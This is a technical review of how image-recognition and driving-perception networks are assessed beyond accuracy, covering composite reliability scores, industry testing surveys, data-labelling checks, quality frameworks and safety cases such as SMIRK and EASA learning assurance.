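In the developers' results, ResNet-50 has the better insertion score and VGG-16 the better deletion score for all nine attribution methods. The developers write that ResNet-50 has both the higher insertion score and the lower deletion score, which would make it better on both, but its average deletion score is higher than VGG-16's.

A difference in confidence could explain this split. VGG-16's average insertion and deletion scores are 77.5% and 77.6% of ResNet-50's, respectively. If VGG-16 were about 22% less confident at every step, its scores would differ in this way even if the two networks' attribution maps were equally good. The averages are therefore no evidence that either network is easier to explain.

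The developers also compare heat maps of one dog photograph and judge ResNet-50 more interpretable because its map is more concentrated, but a concentrated map can still highlight a shortcut. The predicted label, "malamute", is in ImageNet but not in CIFAR-100, so the maps apparently come from different networks than the accuracy results do.

#### Pruning

From the pruning results, the developers conclude that ResNet-50 has less redundancy than VGG-16. The accuracies after removing half of each network show how much this depends on the method:

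| Pruning method | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.3% | 72.6% |
| Taylor | 5.5% | 71.8% |
| Optimal Brain Damage | 27.2% | 72.6% |
| ASL | 49.4% | 54.4% |
| Greg-2 | 77.9% | 70.9% |

Three of the methods damage ResNet-50 more than VGG-16, but with Greg-2, ResNet-50 loses only 1.4 points and VGG-16 loses 1.7. Since Greg-2 can remove half of either network with so little damage, at least half of each is removable. A method that fails at 50% has removed the wrong half. A pruning test therefore gives a lower bound on redundancy, just as an attack gives an upper bound on robustness.

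Greg-2 also normally shrinks weights gradually while training continues, so its good results may partly reflect retraining instead of the original network.

### Merging several scores into one

AI-Compass summarises the five modules in a radar chart, a diagram with one axis per module. The better model on each axis gets 5 points and the other gets a proportional score. The developers conclude that ResNet-50 is better on everything except robustness. Users can choose the measure for each axis, and this choice can reverse the result. The table shows the scores under this rule for two sets of measures from the same experiments, with ResNet-50's score first.

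| Axis | Developers' measure | Scores | Another measure | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic metrics | Precision | 5.00 / 4.58 | Accuracy | 5.00 / 4.58 |
| Basic mutants | Precision with wrong labels | 5.00 / 4.58 | Accuracy with noise | 4.79 / 5.00 |
| Robustness | Average attack success (white-box) | 4.93 / 5.00 | Average attack failure (white-box) | 4.20 / 5.00 |
| Interpretability | Insertion score | 5.00 / 3.88 | Deletion score | 3.88 / 5.00 |
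| Neuron analysis | Largest share removable without losing performance | not given | Accuracy after 50% Taylor pruning | 0.39 / 5.00 |

With the second set, VGG-16 is better on four of the five axes. Each network also gets the same score on the developers' first two axes, because wrong labels reduce both networks' precision by the same factor. The developers' chart therefore counts performance on clean images twice.

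The score on the robustness axis depends on how the tool converts a rate for which lower is better. ResNet-50 scores 4.93 if the tool compares success rates and 4.20 if it compares failure rates. For neuron analysis, it isn't clear whether a higher or lower result is better. A large removable share is good for a company that wants a smaller model, but in Liebenwein and colleagues' experiments, much of the capacity that seemed removable on ordinary images was needed on corrupted ones.

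Readers who judge a radar chart by its area face another problem, because the area depends on the order of the axes. With five scores r₁ to r₅, it is

0.476 × (r₁r₂ + r₂r₃ + r₃r₄ + r₄r₅ + r₅r₁).

Scores of 5, 5, 5, 1 and 1, in that order, give an area of 29.0. The same model's scores give an area of 21.4 when rearranged as 5, 1, 5, 1 and 5.

A weighted average avoids the problem of order but still requires a choice of measures and weights. De, Gudipudi and Panchanan (2023), in *ComplAI*, combine explainability, robustness, performance, fairness and behaviour under drift into a single "Trust Factor". Corso, Karamadian and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems*, define a holistic reliability score as the average of five scores, each from 0 to 1:

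- **Accuracy** on ordinary test data.
- **Robustness to distribution shift**, the model's accuracy on shifted data divided by its ordinary accuracy, averaged over three shifts.
- **Adversarial robustness**, accuracy under attack divided by ordinary accuracy.
- **Calibration**, which measures whether confidence matches accuracy. A calibrated detector is right on 90% of the images for which it reports 90% confidence. The score is 1 minus twice the average gap between the two.
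- **Out-of-distribution detection**, the ability to flag inputs that have nothing to do with the task. The score is the AUC for telling such inputs from ordinary ones.

Two very different detectors can have the same average:

| Score | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Shift | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Attack | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Calibration | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Out-of-distribution detection | 0.75 | 0.60 |
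| Average | 0.70 | 0.70 |

For a car with a protected camera, a carmaker might leave out the attack score, so A would score 0.85 and B 0.75. For a content filter, a company might give attacks 60% of the weight and each other property 10%, so A would score 0.40 and B 0.60. Corso and colleagues say that the application should determine the weights, although they use equal weights throughout their analysis.

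A more serious weakness is that a detector that never finds a pedestrian can get a high average. Suppose it answers "no pedestrian" to every image with 90% confidence, and 10% of the images contain pedestrians in both the original and the shifted data. Its accuracy is 0.90 on both, so its shift score is 1. Attacks can't change its answer, so its attack score is 1. It is right exactly 90% of the time, which matches its confidence, so its calibration score is also 1. It can't flag unusual inputs, so its last score is 0.50. The average of the four scores is 0.88, far higher than the average for A or B.

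Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, use a more careful average called QUBA. They measured 326 ImageNet classifiers on nine dimensions:

- accuracy
- robustness to attacks, corruptions and changes of visual style, as three separate dimensions
- calibration
- balance between classes
- focus on the object instead of the background
- reliance on shape instead of texture
- number of weights and other adjustable values

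They express each result as the number of standard deviations above or below the average model, then take a weighted mean. This puts the dimensions on a common scale, and adding new models later doesn't change the old scores.

Choosing the weights still involves judgement. The three kinds of robustness have a weight of 1/3 each, object focus and shape 1/2 each, and the other four dimensions 1 each, for a total of 6. Robustness as a whole therefore counts for a sixth of the score, the same as the model's size.

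The rankings were fairly stable. When Hesse and colleagues recalculated the averages and standard deviations from random samples of 100 models, the rankings had an average correlation of 0.97. Doubling the weight of one dimension or group usually left the top five much the same, except when the extra weight went to class balance. But QUBA compares models only with each other, so a model can be two standard deviations above average and still miss too many pedestrians. Separate minimum requirements for each property would avoid this, because a small model size could not make up for poor performance at night.

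### Do the properties move together?

Accuracy would be enough to rank models if accuracy, robustness and calibration always rose together. Corso and colleagues tested whether they do on 521 models, using animal photographs from automatic cameras, satellite images, and Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue images for tumour detection. All three datasets include real shifts, such as new camera locations, later years or different hospitals.

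They first sorted the models into seven groups by training method and subtracted each group's average from its scores. This removes correlations that arise only because one method improves several properties at once. Most of the remaining relationships were weak, with R² below 0.2. They conclude that there is almost no intrinsic correlation between the properties. That is a little too strong, since an R² of 0.2 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.45.

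There were some exceptions. Models that were more robust to shift were also better calibrated on all three datasets, mainly because of models that the team had fine-tuned after pretraining on other data. More accurate models tended to be slightly less robust to attacks.

Hesse and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion. Across their 326 models, most dimensions other than calibration and size improved together, and more accurate models were also more robust to attacks.

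The two results are compatible because Hesse and colleagues did not control for differences between training methods. Suppose models trained on large datasets are more accurate and more robust than models trained on small ones, but the two properties are unrelated within each group. Accuracy and robustness will still be correlated across the two groups combined. With 326 models, even a weak correlation of about 0.11 is statistically significant.

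Training methods that improve one property often improve others too. Corso and colleagues found that ensembles, which combine the answers of several models, raised the best holistic score by an average of 0.12 over the best ordinary model. Fine-tuning and two ways of varying the training images each raised it by about 0.08. These figures compare the best model in each group, so they favour methods with many models. Corso (2023) writes in a plain-language summary of the study that fine-tuning and ensembles improve all five properties, but in the full results ensembles did not improve out-of-distribution detection.

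Other methods improve one property but worsen another. Hesse and colleagues compared 19 networks after ordinary training with the same designs after a longer, modernised training recipe. Relative to clean accuracy, accuracy under attack rose from 0.12 to 0.47, while accuracy on corrupted images fell from 0.50 to 0.06. Changes this large need replication, but a developer who checked clean accuracy alone would have missed both, because it rose only from 79% to 80%.

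A developer choosing among similar models can infer little about a model's other scores from one good score. A low correlation between scores means that the other properties could turn out well or badly, so the developer has to measure them. It doesn't imply Corso's stronger claim that a model optimised for only some properties will generally do poorly on the rest.

### Does a better profile predict fewer failures?

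None of these studies tracked models in use and counted their failures. The closest evidence comes from Corso and colleagues' data, in which calibration is linked to robustness to real shifts. This suggests that a calibration test might help predict how well a model performs at a new hospital or with a new camera, though the link may not hold for models not fine-tuned in the same way.

The evidence is most limited for attribution and pruning. Corso and colleagues did not measure interpretability, and Hesse and colleagues left it out because the result depends on the explanation method. Neither group measured how much of a network could be removed. AI-Compass measures both, but it compares only two models per task, which is too few to show whether either measure predicts anything.

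A direct test would need many models and a record of their failures. A carmaker could measure accuracy, robustness, attribution and redundancy for 60 versions of its pedestrian detector before release, then record how many pedestrians each version misses per 1,000 encounters over the following year. It could fit two forecasts of the miss rate, one from accuracy alone and one from all the measurements, and compare them on versions left out of the fitting. If the second forecast were no better, the extra tests might still help engineers find and repair faults, but they would not improve predictions of how often a detector fails.

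Such a study would be difficult because good detectors fail rarely. A version that misses one pedestrian in 10,000 encounters needs about 100,000 encounters to produce ten failures. Carmakers also repair many of the faults they find before release, and release only the versions that pass their tests. The released versions may therefore have such similar test results that even a useful test would seem to predict nothing. A carmaker could partly avoid this by running rejected versions in the background, with no control over the brakes, and comparing their detections with what was actually on the road.

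The results would also apply only to similar cars. Corso and colleagues point out that safety is a property of the complete system. They also note that acceptable failure rates vary widely, from one failure per billion hours for some aviation functions to much higher rates in medicine when the alternative is also risky.

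## How do companies test deep learning systems?

Most companies judge a deep learning system mainly by its score on labelled data. They also check the data, rerun fixed test sets on new versions, simulate situations that would be expensive or dangerous to stage, and monitor the system in use. Neuron coverage, attribution and pruning rarely influence the decision to release a system. Most of the evidence comes from surveys and interviews with volunteers, so the percentages may not hold for the whole industry.

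### Accuracy comes first

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Software Engineering Practice in the Development of Deep Learning Applications*, based a questionnaire on 16 research papers and eight interviews at Baidu, Alibaba and Huawei. They sent it to 822 practitioners and received 195 valid responses, 124 of them from people with more than three years' experience. Respondents could choose several ways of making sure that a deep learning application is correct:

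| Approach | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Testing on benchmarks or large in-house datasets | 66% |
| Using several models for the same function | 46% |
| Code review | 30% |
| Unit tests | 25% |

(The exact percentages fit 197 responses, not 195, but the difference is too small to matter.)

When asked which properties guide their testing, 57% of respondents chose robustness and only 43% chose correctness. Practitioners seem to behave differently when they aren't given a list to choose from. In *Faulty or Ready?*, Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2023) gave 18 practitioners from 17 organisations an imaginary case in which an intern has trained a network to recognise rooms for blind people, and the practitioner has to decide whether the company can release it. The practitioners received the network's accuracy, a table of which rooms it confuses, and some example images.

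The researchers had planted several problems. The training images were bright, professional photographs from the web, while users would take their own pictures at home. Every living room in the training data had a television. Yet the participants concentrated on wrong answers in the test data, and only two mentioned natural changes such as poor light. About three-quarters of the more experienced participants discussed looking for hidden faults only after the interviewer prompted them.

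The gap between 57% and two people out of 18 is unlikely to be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval for the second figure only goes up to about 35%. A more plausible explanation is that a questionnaire reminds people of robustness and lets them decide what the word means. The interviews are probably a better guide to what practitioners look for unprompted, even though the case was imaginary.

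The participants also had no common standard for release. One wanted accuracy above 95% because the users were blind. Others left the threshold to the client, or compared the network with existing models or with people. None had a precise way to weigh one kind of failure against another. In *Testing Machine Learning Systems in Industry*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2022) drew on 87 survey responses and interviews with seven senior practitioners at well-known IT companies. They likewise found that teams analyse test results mainly through metrics, supplemented by their own experience.

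People may also overstate how thoroughly they test. Openja, Khomh and colleagues (2023), in *An empirical study of testing machine learning in the wild*, avoided this problem by reading the test code of 11 open-source projects. They found tests for 17 properties, but developers frequently tested only 20 to 30% of them, including correctness, consistency and efficiency. In the computer vision projects, bias and fairness accounted for 3.9% and security and privacy for 2%. Developers commonly accepted any output within a set tolerance, because random numbers and rounding change the exact result from run to run.

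### Checking the data

In the 2019 survey, 65% of respondents controlled data quality to prevent errors. The most common difficulty in testing was a shortage of test data, which 63% reported. About a third had test data but could not state the correct output (the oracle problem).

More recently, Gopinath, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners, nine of whom work on cars and other safety-critical systems, for *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems*. The interviews took place between April and June 2026 and covered nine organisations. These organisations use automatic rules to catch some defects and have people inspect a sample of the rest. But one engineer explained that a misplaced lane marking in laser scans of a road can pass the automatic check, and there are too many scans for people to inspect them all.

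That engineer's team therefore uses the model to find bad labels. The team trains a first version, runs it over all the data, and sends the sequences with an unusually high loss back for relabelling. This can find mistakes in far more data than people could check, but it misses mistakes that the labellers make consistently. If the labellers never marked people in wheelchairs as pedestrians, the model would learn to ignore those people too, and its loss on those images would be low.

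A label check also cannot find data that nobody recorded, because the remaining data would still look complete and well labelled. A product owner who analyses crashes told Gopinath and colleagues that the most severe ones destroy the recording equipment in the car. The product owner estimated that a dataset of 10,000 crashes might lack only the most important 10%, but that these would account for 95% of fatal accidents.

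### Retesting every new version

Li and colleagues identify two main problems in running the tests. The first is that the components of a machine learning system depend on each other, so a change to one can affect the rest. The second is that a new version of the model can perform worse than the old one. In *Navigating the Testing of Evolving Deep Learning Systems*, You, Wang and colleagues (2025) interviewed 22 developers from different industries about testing systems that change with their users' requirements. They found that such testing remains difficult, though developers have worked out some practical solutions.

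Many teams keep a regression set, a fixed collection of tests that they rerun on each new version. *Exploring ML testing in practice* (Song, Borg and colleagues, 2022) describes a team at Axis Communications in Sweden that develops cameras for counting people in places such as shopping malls. The team has regression sets of different sizes. One runs whenever developers merge new code, another every night and another once a week. Some tests run only the algorithms, while others use the camera hardware.

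The team calculates a separate F1 score for each scene because its cameras operate in such different places. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, where recall is the share of real people that the camera counted. Separate scores also keep a good average from hiding poor results in one scene.

Rare errors matter little for this product, because missing one person in an unusual hat hardly changes the hourly total. But a security camera that misses an intruder crawling beneath it has failed at its main job, so it needs different tests even if the underlying network is similar.

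Developers of self-driving cars also rely heavily on simulation. For *Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lou, Deng and colleagues (2021) interviewed developers at ten companies, then sent out 1,978 questionnaires and received 100 complete responses. Among respondents, 87% used simulation, 57% tested in the real world and 52% tested perception networks separately. These figures are imperfect estimates of company practice because 54% of respondents worked at universities or research institutes.

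Simulation lets developers stage collisions safely and replay recorded drives with each new version of the software. Developers still can't anticipate every situation they need to simulate. Lou's team heard from a developer whose car had trouble distinguishing lane lines at sunset on a Californian highway, a problem that the planned scenarios had not revealed.

Road testing exposes such surprises, but slowly. One developer said that it required 50,000 to 100,000 kilometres. Driving 100,000 kilometres at 50 km/h takes 2,000 hours. By the rule of three, 2,000 hours without a failure would show only that failures are rarer than about one in 670 hours. Lou and colleagues cite targets as strict as one catastrophic failure in ten million hours or more. Showing that a system meets a target of one in ten million hours would take about 30 million hours without a failure, or three million hours of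 computation for a simulator running at ten times real speed. The simulated hours would count only if the simulator were realistic enough.

### Why other methods are rare

Developers of driving systems told Lou's team that they judge perception networks by accuracy, precision, recall and similar measures. About half also used task-specific measures, such as whether detected lane lines stay consistent from one video frame to the next. They did not name neuron coverage, and they have little reason to spend time on it because it predicts errors poorly.

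Saliency maps are more common, but they seldom determine whether a company releases a model. Balayn and colleagues found that practitioners used them to look for faults, to judge from the map's overall shape whether a network had overfitted, and to check a model one last time after choosing it. Most also used them to explain the model to clients or colleagues. One practitioner said, "If something hits 99.9% accuracy, I don't look at the saliency maps anymore." A network that accurate could still rely on a shortcut that works throughout the test set.

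Only three of the 18 participants directly tested their suspected explanations, for example by covering part of an image and checking whether the model's answer changed. Others retrained the model with a possible fix and looked for an improvement, which takes longer and doesn't establish whether the explanation was right.

When companies prune networks, they usually do so to make them small enough to deploy. About a quarter of respondents in the 2019 survey pruned models for this reason. None of the practices in these studies involves pruning a network to find out what its answers depend on.

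Part of the explanation is that most of the practitioners in Balayn's study did not know the research on finding faults in machine learning models. But companies that reviewed the research systematically also found little they could adopt directly.

### What companies found in the research

At Axis, four employees and four researchers wrote down 12 questions about testing and ranked them. They then searched 180 papers from three earlier literature surveys. The most important question was how to test a dataset, which included finding wrong labels and checking whether the images cover enough different situations. The number of candidates fell quickly:

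- 92 papers seemed relevant to at least one of the top three questions.
- 35 seemed relevant to testing a dataset.
- 5 remained after the team excluded those that did not evaluate data or would not work for neural networks trained on images.

None of the five was ready for Axis to use. One was mutation testing, which plants faults in the training data or program and checks whether the test data reveal them. Axis staff found it interesting but doubted it would work at their scale. Researchers had tried it on MNIST and CIFAR-10, whereas Axis has between 100,000 and 10 million images, often in full HD. A full HD image has about 2,000 times as many pixels as a CIFAR-10 image.

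Another Axis team had tried using surprise adequacy to decide which new data to collect, but the calculation did not scale either. That team chose a 2020 method for identifying mislabelled data, which was not included in the three literature surveys. Song and colleagues had found no suitable technique for that problem in the 180 papers, so their failure to find one was partly due to the age of their sources.

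Qunying Song, who led the Axis review, later repeated the exercise with a carmaker. In *From Research to Practice*, Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026) worked with 21 practitioners at a company they do not name, though two of the four authors work at Volvo Cars. Four practitioners proposed 12 questions, and five rated them from 1 to 5. Two questions tied for the highest average rating, 4.4. Both were about end-to-end systems, in which one network handles everything from sensors to controls. The practitioners wanted to know how this design changes testing, and how to argue that the testing is complete.

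Five years earlier, Lou's team had criticised researchers for focusing on end-to-end systems, because 69% of the team's respondents worked on systems with separate modules. At this carmaker, at least, end-to-end systems had since become the most pressing concern.

The search found 1,389 papers, 17 of them relevant. Sixteen described ways to generate dangerous driving scenarios, and one addressed completeness. The practitioners considered most of the methods promising, and some resembled what the company already did. They especially liked one that calculates the hardest situation a car should still be able to handle, because differences between versions are clearest near that limit.

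The practitioners judged adversarial tests by whether the changes could happen on a road. In one paper, a simulated pedestrian wore a T-shirt with an adversarial pattern designed to make the car drive unsafely. The practitioners found this highly relevant because they had seen the colour of someone's clothes make a perception system miss that person. They were much more doubtful about another method that altered individual pixels, since a camera might never record such an image.

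Even useful methods were hard to adopt, because many involved several complicated steps and much of the company's scenario library was recorded drives that engineers could not freely alter. The paper on completeness described how to select real scenarios and generate plausible variations, but Song and colleagues found no agreed way to decide how much coverage is enough or how coverage relates to safety.

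### Surprise adequacy at Hyundai

In Lou's survey, 38% of respondents rated labelling very important, a larger share than for any other need. *Reducing DNN Labelling Cost using Surprise Adequacy* (Kim, Feldt and colleagues, 2020), a study with Hyundai Motor, shows how a research method might reduce the cost of labelling. The study examined a network that assigns every pixel of a road image to a class, such as road, lane or vehicle. Three of the four researchers had invented surprise adequacy, and the fourth worked at Hyundai.

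People have to colour in every region of each image used to train or test such a network. Hyundai keeps its own costs confidential, but at Google Cloud's prices, having three people label each image would cost roughly $300 to $600 per second of video.

The team tested whether Hyundai could skip the images with the lowest surprise adequacy, which are the most similar to the network's training data. The original likelihood-based version was too slow because it compared each new pixel with a large set of training pixels. A new version compared each pixel only with the average for its class, allowing for normal variation. This raised the speed from 249 to about 55,000 pixels per second.

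The researchers measured the network's performance with intersection over union (IoU), the area where the predicted and labelled regions overlap divided by the total area they cover together. If each region has 100 pixels and they share 80, IoU is 80/120, or 0.67. More surprising images generally had lower IoU. The rank correlation between surprise and IoU was −0.72 for road, −0.61 for road markings, −0.56 for vehicles and −0.46 for lanes.

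All 2,186 test images had labels, so the team could simulate leaving some unlabelled. When they skipped the least surprising half, fewer than 5% of the skipped images had an IoU below 0.5 for each of vehicles, lanes and road markings. The company would accept these poor results as correct. More results would count as poor under a stricter threshold.

This could be a worthwhile trade-off during development, when engineers mainly need to know where to look next. It is riskier for a final safety test, because the remaining errors are on images familiar to the network. A team could check for them by labelling a random sample of the skipped images. If 300 such images contained no serious errors, the rule of three would put the rate of serious errors among all the skipped images below about 1%.

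Kim and colleagues also tested whether surprising images are better for retraining. They started with 16,750 images from a later collection and added 10%, 20% or 30% more, chosen for high surprise, for low surprise or at random. The table gives the average IoU for vehicle bodies, which was 0.383 before they added any images.

| Images added | High surprise | Low surprise | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
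| 10% | 0.433 | 0.431 | 0.425 |
| 20% | 0.425 | 0.440 | 0.427 |
| 30% | 0.439 | 0.436 | 0.442 |

Adding data helped in every case, but a different method did best at each size. The team trained only one network for each combination of method and size, and adding 20% high-surprise images did worse than adding 10%, so differences of this size may be noise. The experiment supports using surprise to decide what to label for evaluation more than using it to choose training data.

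### Booking.com's quality framework

Booking.com runs hundreds of machine learning systems for tasks such as recommendations, fraud detection and translation. Castelli, Chouliaras and Goldenberg (2025), in *Maturity Framework for Enhancing Machine Learning Quality*, describe how the company assesses them all. The framework has 25 requirements in seven groups: utility, economy, robustness, modifiability, readiness for production, comprehensibility and responsibility. Many have a minimal version and a full version:

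| Requirement | Minimal version | Full version | First required at level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Beats a simple baseline | Also validates its input data | 1 |
| Fairness | – | A check has found no undesired bias | 1 |
| Testability | Tests cover 20% of the code | Tests cover 80% of the code | 2 |
| Effectiveness | An A/B experiment shows a benefit | A repeat after six months confirms it | 3 |
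| Resilience | At most 30% of automated pipelines fail per quarter | At most 10% fail | 3 |
| Monitoring | Tracks model performance | Also tracks changes in the input features | 3 |
| Explainability | – | The predictions are explainable | 4 |

In an A/B experiment, a company randomly gives some users one version of a system and the rest another, then compares the results. This tests the system on real users instead of labelled examples, but it happens only after release and suits only systems whose mistakes are tolerable, unlike a car's pedestrian detector.

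A system has no gap if it meets the full requirement, a small gap if it meets only the minimal one, and a large gap if it meets neither. These count as 0, 1 and 2. The quality score is

Q = 100 × (1 − sum of gaps / (2 × number of requirements)).

With five small gaps and three large ones, the sum is 11 and the score is 100 × (1 − 11/50) = 78. A large gap lowers the score by only four points, so a system that can't beat a simple baseline could still score 96. To avoid this weakness, the company also assigns each system a maturity level from 1 to 5, with separate minimum requirements, and this system would not reach level 1.

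The level a system needs depends on how important it is to the business. Experiments need level 1, ordinary production systems need level 3, and critical systems need level 5. A system is critical if, for example, more than four teams or products depend on it or it generates over 1% of yearly revenue. Explainability is first required at level 4, so only critical systems need it.

"Robustness" here means that the service stays available, copes with changing traffic, has few pipeline failures and adapts to new data. It doesn't include testing the model on corrupted or adversarial inputs, and the coverage requirement applies to ordinary program code. This is understandable for a travel site, where a broken data feed is more likely than an attacker who alters pixels.

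One such failure affected a model that suggests departure airports for flights. When one of its data sources broke, it began recommending the most popular airport to everyone. Three teams shared responsibility for the model, the data and the product, but none clearly owned the whole system. A review found that clearer ownership and better monitoring and testing could have revealed the problem earlier.

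The company also ran A/B experiments comparing simple, cheap baselines with production systems that nobody regularly retrained. In most cases the baseline was not meaningfully worse. The systems had beaten baselines when first released, so Castelli and colleagues conclude that they had deteriorated. Similar experiments on systems without a clear owner led the company to remove dozens of them. A benchmark score from the original release would not have shown that a system had stopped being useful.

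The rollout took two years. At first, some teams did not know which systems they owned, and others considered the requirements arbitrary or too strict. The company relaxed some rules, trained staff and built a central registry that lets software calculate most of the scores. Quality scores then rose steadily, and more systems met almost every requirement. Monitoring remained a major gap, so the company began building a central service for it.

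These results show that the framework changed what teams do. They are weaker evidence that it prevented failures, because there was no comparison group and the teams knew which requirements would raise their scores. Castelli and colleagues report, without giving figures, that old systems with low scores lost business value while those with high scores kept it. Neglect could have caused both the low scores and the loss of value.

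### Testing tools

Engineers who want to go beyond accuracy can use free software for many of the tests. Three well-known Python libraries cover different parts of the work:

| Tool | What it does | What the engineer still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Robustness Toolbox | Runs attacks such as FGSM and PGD, and offers defences | Which changes to allow, and whether the attack is strong enough |
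| Captum | Calculates attributions for networks built with PyTorch | Which baseline to use, and how to test what the map suggests |
| Deepchecks | Checks data and models for problems such as duplicates, drift and weak subgroups | What caused a problem, and whether it matters |

IBM started the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. An engineer connects a trained network to the toolbox, chooses an attack and a limit ε, and measures accuracy on the altered images. The toolbox also covers attacks that poison training data or steal a model. Meta's Captum includes integrated gradients and several versions of SHAP, and it can run the completeness check that Sundararajan and colleagues recommend for integrated gradients. Deepchecks can automatically run a set of checks, each with a pass or fail condition, whenever the data or the model changes.

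Finding a problem with a model is often easier than explaining it. *An Investigation into Maintenance Support for Neural Networks* (Zohra and Johnson, 2025) describes an imaginary engineer whose model has become less accurate. Deepchecks and SHAP reveal drift and inconsistent feature importance, but the engineer still spends weeks retraining the model and adjusting settings without knowing the cause.

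Zohra and Johnson's interviewees tended to prefer modular tools to a single tool that handles testing, debugging and repair. One argued that the more an integrated tool does, the more assumptions it relies on, and the sooner one will fail. Another thought such a tool would be hard to maintain as datasets change. Interviewees also wrote their own scripts, and one often asked ChatGPT to write the code.

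This is weak evidence about companies because it comes from four interviews with academic researchers, only one of whom mentioned industry experience. Central software also saved teams work at Booking.com, where all production models on the central platform met the requirements for availability, usability and scalability by running on the same serving system. These requirements apply to almost any model, whereas tests for shortcuts or dangerous errors depend much more on the task. A company could therefore run the general checks centrally and let each team choose its own tools for the rest.

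## What do regulators and standards ask for beyond accuracy?

Regulators and standards bodies ask for robustness, suitable data and monitoring as well as accuracy. They rarely set numerical targets, so developers usually have to choose their own and justify them. Even with testing tools, engineers have to decide which changes to test, which results matter and when a system is good enough. For aircraft, cars and medical devices, the developer also has to convince an outside assessor that those decisions were sound.

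### Claims, argument and evidence

Developers can present this justification as a safety case. Suppose a carmaker claims that its detector finds pedestrians at night well enough for a particular car. The evidence is a miss rate of 1% on 1,000 night images of pedestrians. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim: the images resemble the roads where the car will drive, the detector was not trained on them, and a 1% miss rate is tolerable because the radar can also trigger the brakes. If every image shows a lit street, the 1% may be correct, but the argument fails for unlit country roads.

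Hawkins and colleagues developed AMLAS, a method for building a safety case for a learned component in six stages: scope, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage ends with its own argument, and the process involves 34 documents and other items, including datasets and a log of known errors.

Borg and colleagues followed AMLAS for SMIRK, their pedestrian braking system, and published the code, the data and the full safety case. One line of their argument goes like this:

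1. The pedestrian recognition component meets its safety requirements in the specified operating conditions.
2. This holds if the trained model meets a list of performance and robustness requirements.
3. The model meets them on verification data that played no part in its development.
4. Those data are sufficient, the test platform represents the platform on which SMIRK runs, and the testers were independent of the developers.

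Test results support the third step, and a record of how the team tested supports the fourth. The whole argument assumes that an earlier analysis identified the right hazards.

### SMIRK

SMIRK runs only in a driving simulator, and its developers warn against using it in a real car. They limited its operating conditions to a single-lane country road in clear daylight, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic, and at most one pedestrian, who is upright and moves in a straight line at constant speed.

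A radar tracks objects ahead. If the car would hit one within four seconds, a neural network looks for a pedestrian in the camera image. A second network, the anomaly detector, compresses the part of the image around the object and tries to reconstruct it. A poor reconstruction suggests that the object is unlike anything in the training data, so SMIRK rejects it. If the reconstruction is good and the object passes some simple checks, such as not being in mid-air, SMIRK brakes as hard as it can.

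The team added the anomaly detector to reduce false braking, which it judged the more serious of the two main hazards. The driver can still brake if SMIRK misses a pedestrian, but can do almost nothing if it brakes for no reason, and the result could be fatal. The team therefore accepted that SMIRK would miss more pedestrians.

The table shows four of the requirements and the results on the verification data.

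| Requirement | Detector alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|
| Finds at least 93% of pedestrians within 80 m | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Misses at most 7% within 50 m | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| At most 0.1 false detections per 100 images within 80 m | 0.21 | 0.015 |
| Misses a pedestrian more than once in at most 1% of five-image sequences within 80 m | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The 93% figure comes from an example in the AMLAS guidance. The team checked that SMIRK could achieve it, but that doesn't show that 93% is high enough to be safe.

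The complete component fails the last row's written requirement, which allows only 1%. Borg and colleagues conclude that the component meets every requirement, but they compared this result with a limit of 3%.

The results for different pedestrians show another problem. The verification data contain three simulated people, each in about 69,300 images, and none of them appear in the training data.

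| Simulated person | Misses, detector alone | Misses with anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|
| Businesswoman | 74 | 87 |
| Child | 4,126 | 4,329 |
| Male construction worker | 54 | 2,600 |

Over 90% of the misses of the child occurred at more than 80 metres, beyond the distance the requirements cover. The misses of the construction worker are more worrying. The anomaly detector added 2,546 of them, all within 50 metres, perhaps because the work clothes looked unlike the casual and business clothes in the training images. If each person accounts for a third of the images at that distance, the component missed the construction worker about 8% of the time. The limit is 7%, but it applies only to the average. Another requirement is that SMIRK should recognise pedestrians whatever their appearance, but it sets no numerical limit. Borg and colleagues describe children as the most troublesome group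 and don't discuss the construction worker.

The team then tested the whole system in 25 simulated encounters with a pedestrian. There were 2,430 possible combinations of speed, distance, direction and other settings, so the team chose encounters that together covered every pair of values. SMIRK began braking at the first opportunity in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23.

In one of the two collisions, it slowed the car from 11 to 3.1 metres per second before impact. In the other, a pedestrian 20 metres away ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second, and the car had slowed only to 15.99 when it hit them. Hard braking should have slowed the car by several metres per second in the second or so before impact, and Borg and colleagues don't explain why it didn't.

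SMIRK also passed 25 repeats with small random variations. Even if all 50 runs were independent and typical of real encounters, they would show only that SMIRK fails to brake in fewer than about 6% of cases.

Other gaps remain within the narrow operating conditions:

- The only objects that SMIRK had to ignore were simple shapes such as cones and cubes, so the tests say little about animals or road signs.
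- The complete component found only 78% of pedestrians who were partly outside the camera's view.
- The anomaly detector was unreliable at close range, so the team turned it off for objects within 10 metres.
- The team did not test adversarial attacks, because the road-safety standard it followed excludes them.

### Learning assurance in aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has the most developed approach to certifying learned components. It calls this approach learning assurance. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, describe a process that EASA developed with the Swiss company Daedalean:

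1. **Requirements.** Engineers define what the system must do and which requirements apply to the learned component.
2. **Data management.** They collect, label and process separate data for training, choosing between models, and testing.
3. **Learning process management.** Before training, they choose the metrics, the candidate networks and the rule for selecting one.
4. **Training.** They train and compare the candidates without using the test data.
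5. **Learning process verification.** They evaluate the chosen model on the test data, examine how well its performance generalises, and pass its failures to the safety assessment.
6. **Implementation.** They convert the model to run on the aircraft's hardware.
7. **Inference model verification.** They check that the converted model is still accurate enough, and that it meets its limits on time and memory.
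8. **Independent data and learning verification.** They check that the data were complete, representative and correctly used.
9. **Requirements verification.** They test the finished system against the original requirements.

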